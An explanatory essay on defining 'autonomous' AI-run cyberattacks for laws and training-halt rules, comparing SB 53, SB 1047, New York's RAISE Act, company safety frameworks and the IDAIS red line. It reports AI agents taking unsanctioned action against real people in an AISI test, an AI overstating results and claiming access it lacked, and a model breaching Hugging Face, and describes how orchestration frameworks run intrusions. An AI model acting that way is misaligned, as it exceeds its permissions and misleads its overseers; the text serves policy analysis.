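# How much human direction disqualifies an AI-run intrusion from counting as autonomous

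## AI-run intrusions and rules that could halt AI training

An intrusion is an unauthorised entry into a computer system and what the attacker then does inside it. For decades people directed intrusions and used software to speed up particular steps. Since 2025 security researchers have reported intrusions in which an AI system did most of the work. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports the strongest claim of autonomy so far. In November 2026 Google's analysts described an attack that they believe ran from start to finish with no human in the loop.

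AI companies and researchers have proposed rules that would delay or stop the training of AI systems with dangerous abilities. The ability to carry out a cyberattack "without humans" is an obvious one for such a rule to cover, but it is hard to define because people have played some part in every recorded attack.

### The phases of an intrusion

Calder Freight is a fictional haulage company with sixty employees, a public website where customers book deliveries, and an internal network that holds its accounts and contracts. An attacker who wants the contracts would typically work through six phases.

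The first stage is reconnaissance, in which the attacker lists the machines that Calder exposes to the internet, works out which software each one runs and collects employees' names from the company's website. The attacker then looks for a flaw, either by matching Calder's software against public lists of known weaknesses or by studying it for a new one. Here the attacker discovers that the address field in the booking form also accepts commands to the server. In the exploitation stage, the attacker uses this flaw to send a command through the form and gain control of the web server.

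That server holds little of value, but the attacker finds a password in one of its settings files, where an administrator had saved it so that a nightly backup could run. This step is called credential theft. The attacker uses the password to log in to the backup machine, and from there logs in to the accounts server. Spreading from the first compromised machine to others in the network is called lateral movement. The last phase is exfiltration, in which the attacker copies the contracts out of Calder's systems.

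Real intrusions generally follow this order, though attackers may go back a phase or two when a stolen password has expired or a server turns out to be empty. *A double-edged bleeding edge*, a classification of AI threats from the security company Sophos, records much the same sequence in an espionage campaign that came to light in 2025: the attackers scanned internet-facing services, exploited a flaw in a public web server, stole login keys and cloud access tokens, then moved through the victim's cloud systems.

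### Agents and orchestration frameworks

A language model on its own only produces text. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, uses tools and decides its next step from the results. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of such systems, similarly defines an agent as able to plan and take actions towards a goal over many iterations. At Calder, the model would output a request to scan the booking website, and ordinary software would run the scan and return the result. If the scan showed an outdated program, the model might next request a test for a flaw in that program. Because the model bases each new request on what came back, nobody has to write out the sequence beforehand.

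An intrusion can last days and involve thousands of such steps, more than a single run of a model handles well. Attackers therefore build an orchestration framework, which is software that assigns tasks to one or more agents, stores their progress and moves the operation from phase to phase. One agent maps Calder's machines and saves the map, then the framework starts another agent, gives it the map and assigns it the booking form. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems under attack conditions, describes the framework behind the 2025 espionage campaign in *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*. That framework split the work into small technical tasks that each looked like routine security maintenance. The attackers used familiar open-source tools for the hacking and put their effort into the software that connected those tools to the model.

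AI can also take part in an intrusion without executing any of it. Someone attacking Calder might paste scan results into a chatbot, ask which flaw fits them, receive a few lines of code and run the code by hand. Sophos places attacks like this at one end of a gradient, where a model produces code or a fraudulent message and a human takes over. Attacks that use a model while they run are in the middle. Sophos gives the example of LameHug, malicious software from 2025 that queried a language model for new commands on each machine it reached in the Ukrainian government. At the other end, an agent performs the steps towards a goal that a human has set. Human involvement varies even at this end, because an attacker may break in by hand and pass only the later phases to an agent.

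The International AI Safety Report 2026 made the same distinction between assisting and executing. According to the technology news site TechInformed, it found that AI systems could help with many parts of an attack but could not reliably carry out a long sequence alone. Agents issued irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were and failed to recover from simple errors. That finding is now out of date. The system that Google's analysts found in November and named exploit_agent compares widely used software before and after each security update to infer which flaw the update repaired. It then writes an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) and launches it against machines that do not yet have the update. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) adds that the analysts found victims' stolen data on the same server. Google did not disclose how many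 organisations the system had broken into, and it noted that some AI-written exploits fail.

### Halts that a capability sets off

Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, over weeks or months. They cannot always predict which new abilities will emerge during training. In a capability-triggered halt, a developer or a group of states commits in advance to stop training when a system shows a named ability. The commitment has to specify the ability, a test for it, who runs the test and when, and what would allow training to resume, such as better protection of the weights against theft. The rule contains an autonomy trigger if training must stop when a system shows it can attack without humans, or when such an attack actually occurs.

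The line should be set beforehand because halting training can cause a developer to lose ground to its competitors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced in November 2026 that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes his view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American competitors are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer facing such a delay has a strong incentive to argue that its system has not crossed the line, which is easier to do if the line is vague.

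*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the delay, also contains the most prominent current proposal for government power over training. It rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, and instead sets out five principles for legislation. An earlier Anthropic paper, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had asked for a government power to block or deter the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The November principles also cover training inside the company. Under the main provisions, quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), government could block the release, internal use or training of a frontier model that presents an unacceptable risk to the public. It could also block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. For perhaps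 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.

None of these provisions, as Lifland quotes them, defines an autonomous cyberattack. Amodei comes closest when he discusses recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. He describes a spectrum that runs from writing code for filtering data to models that build their own successors "without any human intervention and understanding", and he asks for a principled line somewhere between. His waiting period sets a number of days, which a qualified agency could increase substantially, rather than really drawing a line based on how much humans took part. A rule about cyberattacks could also use a waiting period, but it would delay systems that pose no special danger.

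Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, doubts that capability thresholds are the right tool. Given the state of risk assessment, he expects contested judgement calls over whether to block a model, however well the law describes the procedure. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. He still supports giving government the power to block models, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own products.

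Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute avoid much of this difficulty in their proposal for an international agreement led by the United States and China. The agreement would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous lines of research, and it centres on verification because the parties do not trust each other. Inspectors can measure scale without determining what a model can do or whether a human helped it. But scale is only a proxy for danger. A cap stops harmless systems along with dangerous ones, and a more efficient training method can produce the feared ability below the cap. These problems are the argument for naming abilities in the rules despite Lifland's objection.

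No international mechanism for either approach exists yet. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of AI companies wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace AI development deliberately, and asked the United States government to support an effort to build them.

### Why such a rule might mention autonomy

A rule could be based only on the ability to break into well-defended networks, regardless of whether people or the AI do the work. The arguments for adding an autonomy condition are about what changes when people are no longer involved.

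One change is that attackers can exploit known flaws faster. When a software maker publishes an update, anyone who studies it can learn where the old version was weak, and a company like Calder may take weeks to install it. Otto reports that after an October 2026 update repaired two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, though most did not work. An attacker who can test and launch exploits without waiting for a person can make more attempts before targets install the update. The danger therefore does not depend on AI inventing new methods of attack. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat group, told Matthews that attackers are mostly still going after known, unrepaired flaws, only much faster and at greater scale.

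Autonomy also makes the number of victims depend less on skilled labour. Four experienced criminals can attack only a handful of companies at once, whereas an operator (the person or group that sets up and runs an attack) can start as many copies of an agent as they can afford to run. According to Irregular, the AI in the 2025 espionage campaign worked at a scale that no human team could match, but it regularly overstated its results and claimed access that it did not have. People had to check whether stolen credentials worked, which slowed the campaign. Had the system been able to verify its own results, the number of skilled staff would have mattered much less.

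A person working through Calder's network might also decide to stop, either because they notice that the company delivers medicines to hospitals or because they fear prison. Criminal law relies largely on people who can be deterred in this way. When an agent runs unattended, the law has nobody to deter at the moment of the act, and the operator may not know what the agent is doing. This happened to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, when agents in one of its own tests took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team found out from unusual data transfers leaving the research systems.

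These reasons do not all support the same definition. Speed and scale depend on how much human labour an attack needs, while restraint depends on whether anyone has the chance and the will to intervene. An attack on Calder might need ten minutes of human work but have a person watching who could end it. Another might need days of checking by junior staff who have no say in whether it continues. A rule-maker worried about mass attacks would call the first more autonomous, while one worried about losing human restraint would choose the second, or at least hesitate to choose the first.

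### The trouble with "without humans"

Read literally, the phrase never applies. Somebody wrote exploit_agent, put it on a server and supplied the access keys for the AI models behind it. Otto mentions a configuration file with Russian-language instructions on where to enter the keys for "auto-exploitation". Google can still describe the intrusion as free of humans because its description begins after the setup. A developer who wanted to avoid a halt could include the setup and point to the person who typed in the keys.

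Matthews describes exploit_agent as able to attack without a hacker directing each step. Read loosely, that description also fits a password-guessing script left running overnight, or the Morris worm, which a graduate student released in November 1988. The worm spread by itself to thousands of computers, around a tenth of the internet at the time, within about a day. A rule that halted AI training on this reading would be too broad, because simple programs would have triggered it decades ago.

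One response is to separate automation from autonomy. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) proposes six levels, modelled on the scale for self-driving cars, and distinguishes agents from older scanners by their capacity to reason about an approach and change it as they go. This excludes the worm, which followed fixed instructions. The distinction helps less at the top of the scale, where Level 5 requires an AI to handle all security tasks in all conditions with no human intervention. A criminal group could rob Calder with a less capable system. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium from September, stated that fully autonomous agents were not yet in operation, and two months later Google announced an attack with no human in the loop. Both can be right because they use "autonomous" differently, which reflects the gap between ideals like Level 5 and actual attacks.

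Some of the confusion comes from treating autonomy and capability as the same thing. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to operate without user involvement, regardless of how well it performs. A weak agent designed to run unattended on a simple job therefore has more autonomy than a highly capable one that must consult its user before every action.

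The same separation gives two ways to write an autonomy trigger. Under a conduct test, investigators would use server logs, seized machines and the AI provider's records to establish what humans and AI did in an actual attack. Under a capability test, evaluators would measure what an AI system could do without human help by running it in a cyber range, a simulated network where attacks can be carried out safely. The two tests can give different results. Suppose a strong agent breaks into Calder while a cautious criminal approves each command. Investigators applying the conduct test would find a human at every step, although the agent might have managed alone, which is why it matters whether the attack would have succeeded without the human steps. Now suppose a weak agent gets in unattended because Calder left a default password on its web server. Investigators would find no human involvement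 during the attack, yet the same agent might fail against any competent defence. A capability test suits a halt on training better in one respect, because evaluators can run it before anyone is harmed. But it measures performance in a simulation, and evaluators can miss abilities that a determined attacker would draw out.

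## How laws and safety frameworks word the absence of humans

In September 2025 California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the first state law specifically about the most powerful AI models, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. It applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers must report certain incidents, and the largest developers must publish plans for managing "catastrophic risks", which include a cyberattack that an AI system carries out without meaningful human involvement.

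The full text, which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". In the third case, the conduct must be a cyberattack, or must be something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.

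An unattended agent that robbed Calder Freight would meet the condition about humans, but the loss would still be far below the damage threshold. Even if an agent stole $250,000 from each of 5,000 companies, for a total of $1.25 billion, a developer could argue that these were 5,000 separate incidents, each below the threshold. The July 2025 draft, summarised in Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), left less room for that argument because it counted harm from a single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The enacted law kept only "incident", which suits AI-run intrusions poorly because much of the worry about them is that one operator can attack so many targets.

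### Reading California's clause

"Meaningful" is better read as applying to all three nouns, so that the conduct must lack meaningful oversight, meaningful intervention and meaningful supervision. The word could in principle describe only "oversight", the noun nearest to it, in which case any human intervention, even one keystroke, would take an attack outside the clause. That reading is hard to defend because "human" stands between "meaningful" and "oversight" and plainly applies to all three nouns. It would be strange to apply one adjective to the whole list and the other only to its first item.

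The clause applies only if all three are absent. An operator who watches every step of an agent's attack but touches nothing has not intervened. But if attentive watching is meaningful supervision, the attack falls outside the clause even though the agent did all the work. Future of Privacy Forum shortens the clause to conduct "without meaningful human intervention", which would cover the watched attack, so the law is narrower than the summary suggests.

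The clause also doesn't specify which humans count. It could mean anybody, including the criminal who runs the attack, or only a person responsible for preventing harm, such as an employee of the developer or a lawful user. If a criminal personally directs a billion-dollar attack, the attack is excluded under the broad reading because there is plenty of human supervision, but included under the narrow one because nobody responsible for preventing harm is supervising.

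Most of the textual evidence favours the broad reading. The clause refers to "human" oversight without qualification, whereas the provision on evading control names the model's "frontier developer or user", so the drafters could specify particular people when they wanted to. The drafting history also supports the broad reading. The July draft treated the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" as a dangerous capability regardless of human involvement, and by September the legislature had added the condition about humans. A September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists narrower definitions among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The addition would have narrowed the bill much less if an attacker's own supervision did not count.

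The narrow reading still has some support. "Oversight" and "supervision" usually describe the work of someone who is answerable for the result, and few people would call a gang leader's orders oversight. The law's opening findings also mention AI-enabled hacking as an example of catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions". Malicious use nearly always involves a person who intends harm, so if that person's involvement keeps the clause from applying, the law leaves out much of the hacking its own findings describe.

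### From "limited" to "no meaningful"

SB 53 followed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The final text of California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) did use "limited". One provision covered mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, caused by an AI model acting "with limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that would be a serious crime if a human did it. A separate provision covered models that conducted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or gave precise instructions for them, with no condition about human involvement.

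A Senate Judiciary Committee analysis describes an earlier version of the bill that applied when a model "autonomously engages in conduct" for which a person could be prosecuted. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* also uses "autonomously". Replacing that word with "limited" human involvement at least gave a court something to look for, although the bill did not say how much involvement counted as limited.

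New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, moved in the same direction. An early Senate version covered a model that acts with "limited human intervention". A later version, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), changed this to "no meaningful human intervention". The 2026 amendments, in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adopted California's clause with all three nouns. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

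A hypothetical example shows what the change from "limited" to "no meaningful" excludes. Three operators send the same agent into the same large network, and each attack does more than $1 billion in damage. The example assumes that an attacker's own involvement counts. The first operator starts the agent on Friday evening and does not look at it again until Monday. The second spends ten minutes on Saturday reading the agent's summary and telling it to target the accounts server instead of the mail server. The third spends the weekend reviewing and approving every command.

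A rule about "limited" human involvement would cover the attack whose operator stayed away, and very probably the one whose operator spent ten minutes redirecting the agent. A rule about "no meaningful" involvement would cover only the first, since choosing which server to attack is a real decision. The July draft of SB 53 would have covered all three. The attack with the ten-minute redirection matters most because so many recorded attacks resemble it, with an AI doing most of the work and people stepping in now and then.

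The change also alters the effect of "or". "No oversight, intervention, or supervision" requires all three to be missing, but under "limited oversight, intervention, or supervision" a prosecutor could argue that only one needs to be limited. An attacker who watched constantly but rarely intervened might therefore have fallen within SB 1047, but would probably fall outside SB 53. New York similarly narrowed its clause when it went from one noun to three. Watching without acting is not intervention, so it would not have taken an attack outside the 2025 wording, but it may take one outside the amended wording.

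Both SB 1047 and the 2025 version of the RAISE Act had a separate reporting category for a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". Under this wording, behaviour is autonomous if nobody asked for it, whether or not anyone was watching. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act have no equivalent category, although both cover models that escape control or deceive their developers in certain harmful circumstances.

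### What the state laws require

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act both require a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds and how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Because the framework must address future risks, the clause about human involvement is part of a capability test, in which the developer has to consider what its model could do if nobody supervised it. Neither law orders a halt to training when a model can attack alone or has done so.

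The same clause becomes a test of conduct once harm has occurred. Harm that results from a catastrophic risk is a "critical safety incident", which California requires developers to report within 15 days of discovering it. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to believe that one has. Both states require disclosure to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

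The reporting duty depends on facts a developer may not have. Its records could show an agent sending thousands of requests with no new instructions from a person, but not whether the attacker was watching the results on another screen or had checked a stolen password by hand. Under the broad reading of "human", either fact could matter. A developer that would rather not report an incident could point to this uncertainty, and New York's shorter deadline leaves less time to resolve it.

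The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. However, both laws require large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. If a company commits in its framework to halt training and then ignores that commitment, the state can seek a penalty. The company can rewrite the commitment, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

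The two earlier bills had stricter consequences. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required them to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", including stopping training, and to describe in advance when they would do it. The 2025 RAISE Act would have banned deployment in cases of unreasonable risk. As the legislatures weakened these consequences, they also narrowed the wording about humans. This is the opposite of what one might expect, since a more drastic consequence seems to call for a narrower trigger. The change probably reflects political compromise more than a settled view of what autonomy is. Negotiators who use "no meaningful" in a rule for halting training would be borrowing the phrase from laws about disclosure.

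New York is better placed than California to supply a definition. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to adopt rules under the RAISE Act, while California's law gives its responsible agency no comparable power. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to definitions each year, but only for "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", not for the wording about human involvement. Federal action could interfere with either law, because a presidential executive order directs agencies to challenge state AI rules they consider too burdensome.

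### Company thresholds

AI companies write their own thresholds in safety frameworks. These are capability tests in which evaluators control how much help a model receives. A tester can give a model a goal and no further input, so nobody has to reconstruct what an unknown attacker did.

OpenAI's framework has two levels for cybersecurity. A model reaches the lower level, High, if it can develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems or "meaningfully assist" with complex intrusions, as OpenAI described the level when preparing for such models. How much a human contributes does not affect whether a model reaches High. "Meaningfully" here refers to how much the AI helps people, whereas "meaningful" in the state laws refers to how much people are involved in what the AI does.

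The higher level, Critical, does depend on the absence of humans. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways to reach it. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems "without human intervention". It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". The first route covers discovering flaws and writing exploits, so a model could meet it without running an intrusion from start to finish. The second covers the whole attack and allows humans to supply only the goal.

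In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it was developing. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level. The announcement, *Path to Astra*, described the model as able to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step", given the right tools and access. This is looser than the threshold's "without human intervention", because a person could intervene at every tenth step without guiding each one. *Path to Astra* also mentions tools and access, which the threshold leaves out. Someone has to build the orchestration framework and connect the model to the network, and the threshold does not specify how much of that work people can do if the model is still to count as acting alone.

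OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards for a model rated Critical while it is still in development, whatever the plans for release. It also commits the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet the Critical standard. In practice, the company paused only some of its work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and suspended many uses of Astra until they met stricter security requirements, but other work on Astra continued.

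It is hard to say how much of this the threshold caused, because another unreleased OpenAI model had recently breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI cites both events as reasons for slowing down. One strength of a capability threshold, which the August decision does show, is that a company can act on the possibility that a model has crossed it. OpenAI began restricting work on Astra more than three weeks before it reached a firm conclusion. But the threshold may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds.

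Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had a "cyber autonomy" level for a model that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security. An agent that could reliably break into companies like Calder would reach this level but might be far below OpenAI's Critical level, which requires success against hardened systems. If a model approached DeepMind's level before protections were ready, the framework provided for pausing deployment or development, or for additional measures such as more precise testing.

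By September 2025 Google DeepMind had replaced this level with one based on "uplift", meaning how much a model helps people cause severe harm through high-impact cyberattacks. A model can reach the new level by making a human team far more destructive, so evaluators do not have to decide whether it acted alone. The drawback is that uplift does not distinguish an attack that needs skilled staff from one that a single operator could repeat a thousand times, except where the difference affects the expected harm.

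Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, describes an "automated end-to-end" compromise of a corporate-scale network protected by best practices such as fully updated software. "End-to-end" means the automation must cover the whole attack, which OpenAI's first route to Critical does not require. But Meta's wording does not mention humans, and "automated" could describe a process that pauses for human approval. Meta committed to stop development if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario of this kind and the company could not reduce the risk. A model could therefore carry out the attack without triggering a halt, for example if attackers could already do the same with other tools.

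### The IDAIS-Beijing red line

The best-known international wording comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants proposed several red lines for AI, including that no AI system should be able to autonomously execute cyberattacks that result in serious financial losses or equivalent harm.

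The phrase "able to" makes this a capability test, so an AI system could cross the line before anyone used it in an attack. The damage requirement is also much lower than in the state laws. "Serious" losses could mean the ruin of one haulage company or a billion dollars across an industry. The scientists wanted developers to have to show that their systems would not cross the red lines, but the statement has no legal force and does not trigger a halt. The word "autonomously" is the statement's only reference to the absence of humans. A strict reading might exclude any system that needs a person to choose the target, while a looser one could include the agent that needed ten minutes of correction.

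### Terms without definitions

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act define "property" and "affiliate", but not "cyberattack", "meaningful", "oversight", "intervention" or "supervision". SB 1047 did not define "limited". OpenAI's announcements about Astra do not specify how much a person can do before a model is no longer acting "without human intervention", or how detailed a "high level" goal can be before it becomes a plan. Meta does not define "automated" either, and the Beijing statement does not define "autonomously".

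The undefined terms matter most when they determine whether a developer must stop training, because stopping as a precaution is far more disruptive than reporting an incident that may not qualify. The table compares the wordings. For the two state laws, the entry on whose involvement counts uses the broad reading of "human", which has better support in the text.

| Text | Words about humans | Conduct or capability | Whose involvement counts | Consequence |
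|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; no such condition for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Both | Not specified | Ban on release if the risk is unreasonable; ability to shut down training |
| SB 53, California (2025) | "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Capability for risk planning, conduct for incident reports | Probably any human, including the attacker | Published framework; report within 15 days |
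| RAISE Act, New York (as amended 2026) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Published framework; report within 72 hours |
| OpenAI, Critical level (2025) | "without human intervention", or "given only a high level desired goal" | Capability | Anyone helping the model during a test | Safeguards during development; halt until the company specifies adequate controls |
| Google DeepMind, cyber autonomy level (2024) | "fully automating" attacks | Capability | Not specified | Possible hold on deployment or development |
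| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level (2025) | None | Capability | Not relevant | Security and deployment safeguards |
| Meta (2025) | "automated end-to-end" | Capability | Not specified | Halt if the model uniquely enables the scenario and the company cannot reduce the risk |
| IDAIS-Beijing statement (2024) | "autonomously" | Capability | Not specified | None in law; developers should show that systems stay within the line |

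## Instructions given before the attack begins

Advance direction is everything a person decides about an attack before the AI starts on it, including the goal, any limits, the steps to follow and whatever the person has built into the software. All the AI-run intrusions described so far had some. Autonomy is therefore better judged by how much the instructions leave for the model to choose, since hardly any attack would count as autonomous if any advance direction disqualified it.

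### What different instructions leave open

Suppose an operator wants the contracts held by Calder Freight. The instructions could take several forms.

| Form | What the operator supplies | What the model still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Bare goal | "Get the customer contracts from Calder Freight" | Which machines to examine, which flaw to use, in what order to work and when to give up |
| Goal with limits | The same goal, plus orders to keep the booking site running and to stop if staff notice | Any route that stays within the limits |
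| Step-by-step playbook | A text file with orders to test the booking form, search the web server's settings files for passwords and try them on other machines | How to carry out each step, what counts as a password and what to do when a step does not fit |
| Orchestration code | A program that starts one agent to map the network, another to break in and another to steal credentials | Everything within a phase, but not the order of the phases |

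A single limit can leave an agent less choice than a long playbook does, so the table does not rank instructions from least to most control. An agent that may use only one stolen password, for example, has almost no choice about how to get in. The model may misread a playbook or skip a step. Orchestration code is more binding because it controls when each agent starts, so lateral movement cannot begin until the program reaches that phase. Within the phase, though, the agent might have only a goal and no instructions for reaching it.

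An attack launched with only a goal can still rely on a good deal of direction from the people who built the tool. Kidwai (2026), in *Google Issues Ominous Warning*, describes ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, normally with the owner's permission. The user supplies only a target and an objective. A planner model divides the work among other agents, which look for exposed files, probe login systems and test password-reset features. If a security system blocks them, they change their internet address and try again. The developers of ARTEX had already worked out how a team of agents should divide up an attack, even though the operator may have typed only one sentence.

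One way to measure how much the instructions leave for the model to decide is to imagine giving them to an ordinary program with no language model. If the program could complete the attack, the instructions left the model nothing to decide. Otherwise, the model has to make a choice at each point where the program would get stuck.

### Automation and autonomy

Nobody steered the Morris worm after its release in 1988. It tried several ways into each machine, including a flaw in a common mail program and a built-in list of likely passwords. It also checked whether a copy of itself was already running there, and one time in seven it carried on even if it found one. Its behaviour therefore varied with what it found, but its author had written every option and every rule for choosing between them. NotPetya, which Russian military hackers released in 2017 through an update to Ukrainian accounting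 software, also spread without further human direction. It stole passwords from each machine it reached and used them to get into others.

If autonomy meant only the absence of people during the attack, both worms would be more autonomous than most of the AI-run intrusions reported since 2025. *Cybersecurity AI* avoids this result by distinguishing automation from autonomy. The paper, by the roboticist Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, calls a factory robot that repeats the same weld automated, and reserves "autonomous" for systems that adapt to situations their designers never explicitly programmed. Google's analysts, quoted in Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off*, similarly write that attackers have long used scripts but are now building systems that reason through complex tasks and make "dynamic decisions".

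A language model is also a program, with weights its developer fixed before the attack, and perhaps it too chooses nothing that its makers did not put there, but its actions are harder to know beforehand. A careful reader of the Morris worm's code could have listed every kind of move it might make. Nobody wrote down what a model should do on finding a backup password in a settings file at Calder, and neither its developer nor its operator could have worked out the answer from the weights. The difference is partly one of degree, since long programs also surprise their authors. The Morris worm spread far faster than its author seems to have intended, but it did so by following his instructions, while an agent can do something that no instruction mentions.

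### Published levels of autonomy

The six levels that Mayoral-Vilches proposes depend on which tasks a security tool can perform on its own.

| Level | What the tool does on its own | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no tools | Nothing, because the person works without tools | None in practice |
| 1, manual tools | Carries out commands, while a person makes every decision | Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits |
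| 2, assisted by a language model | Plans, while a person acts | PentestGPT |
| 3, semi-automated | Plans, scans and exploits in well-defined situations | AutoPT, Vulnbot |
| 4, cybersecurity AIs | Also deals with the flaws it finds, with minimal human intervention | CAI, the author's own project |
| 5, autonomous | All security tasks in all conditions | None when he wrote in 2025 |

The worm doesn't fit any level of this scale, because it scanned and exploited without help but planned nothing. Mayoral-Vilches puts scripted exploits among the lower levels, which seems right if the question is who made the decisions. But Level 1 assumes constant human control, and nobody was controlling the worm. Level 3, in which a tool executes complete attack sequences in specific situations, describes what the worm did but would rank it above a chatbot that can plan an attack. The scale treats running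 without a person and making choices as a single measure, and the worm did only the first.

The scale also suits criminal attacks poorly because a tool can't get beyond Level 3 unless it handles mitigation, meaning countermeasures against the flaws it finds. An agent that robbed Calder with no help would count as "semi-automated", because the attacker would have no reason to make it repair the booking form afterwards. The requirement makes sense for grading products for security teams, but a rule about attacks would have to drop it.

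The Sophos gradient grades attacks rather than tools, as AI-generated, AI-augmented or AI-orchestrated. In an AI-orchestrated attack, the AI drives and the human is a passenger who sets the destination. The gradient correctly excludes the worm, but only because the worm contains no AI. It is less helpful with playbooks. A human who gives the AI a list of every step has directed the attack much more than one who only sets the goal, yet Sophos would call both attacks AI-orchestrated.

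Mancini (2026) reports in *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'* that in November the company's analysts placed the threat at Stage 5 of Google's own scale, where AI models carry out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. This description doesn't specify whether the operator's instructions were a sentence or a manual. Investigators cannot easily find out from standard records either, because they usually classify an attacker's actions with ATT&CK, a catalogue of known techniques. When Anthropic classified 13,873 observations of malicious activity this way, all of them fitted the catalogue's categories, but the behaviours that distinguished the most dangerous attackers had no entries of their own. Sophos names some of the missing behaviours, including real-time decisions about where to go next. A log coded with ATT&CK can therefore show that someone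 stole a password without showing whether a person, a playbook or a model decided to look for it.

### The six-hour credential theft

In September 2026 Google's analysts described a theft in which the attacker did use playbooks. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker, who apparently wanted money, first broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and then assembled a framework there from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions. Text files prepared in advance served as playbooks for scanning other systems and harvesting their credentials. The operation took less than six hours and compromised thousands of credentials. Its traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own internet addresses.

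The attacker supplied the prompt and the instructions. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the agents managed the scanning, fixed problems as they came up and rotated between internet addresses without manual intervention. Address rotation is weak evidence that the agents made choices, because ITPro's phrase "IP rotation logic" sounds like an existing rule that an ordinary script could have followed. Troubleshooting is better evidence, because an attacker who had foreseen an error would probably have covered it in the instructions. But it can mean anything from retrying a failed connection to rewriting a broken tool, and the news coverage gives no example. CyberInsider adds that the techniques were familiar. Google's researchers thought the campaign was significant because of how quickly and independently the agents combined them.

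It is less clear who did the initial break-in. ITPro first credits the agents but later attributes it to the attacker, as SiliconANGLE does. The second version is more plausible, since the attacker seems to have needed the cloud access to set up the agents. In that case a person made the first entry, perhaps with some help from AI, and the agents carried out the mass theft that followed. Whether direction came "before the attack" then depends on whether the attack began with the break-in or with the theft. The playbooks came before the theft of the credentials, but the attacker was already inside one victim's systems when the agents started work.

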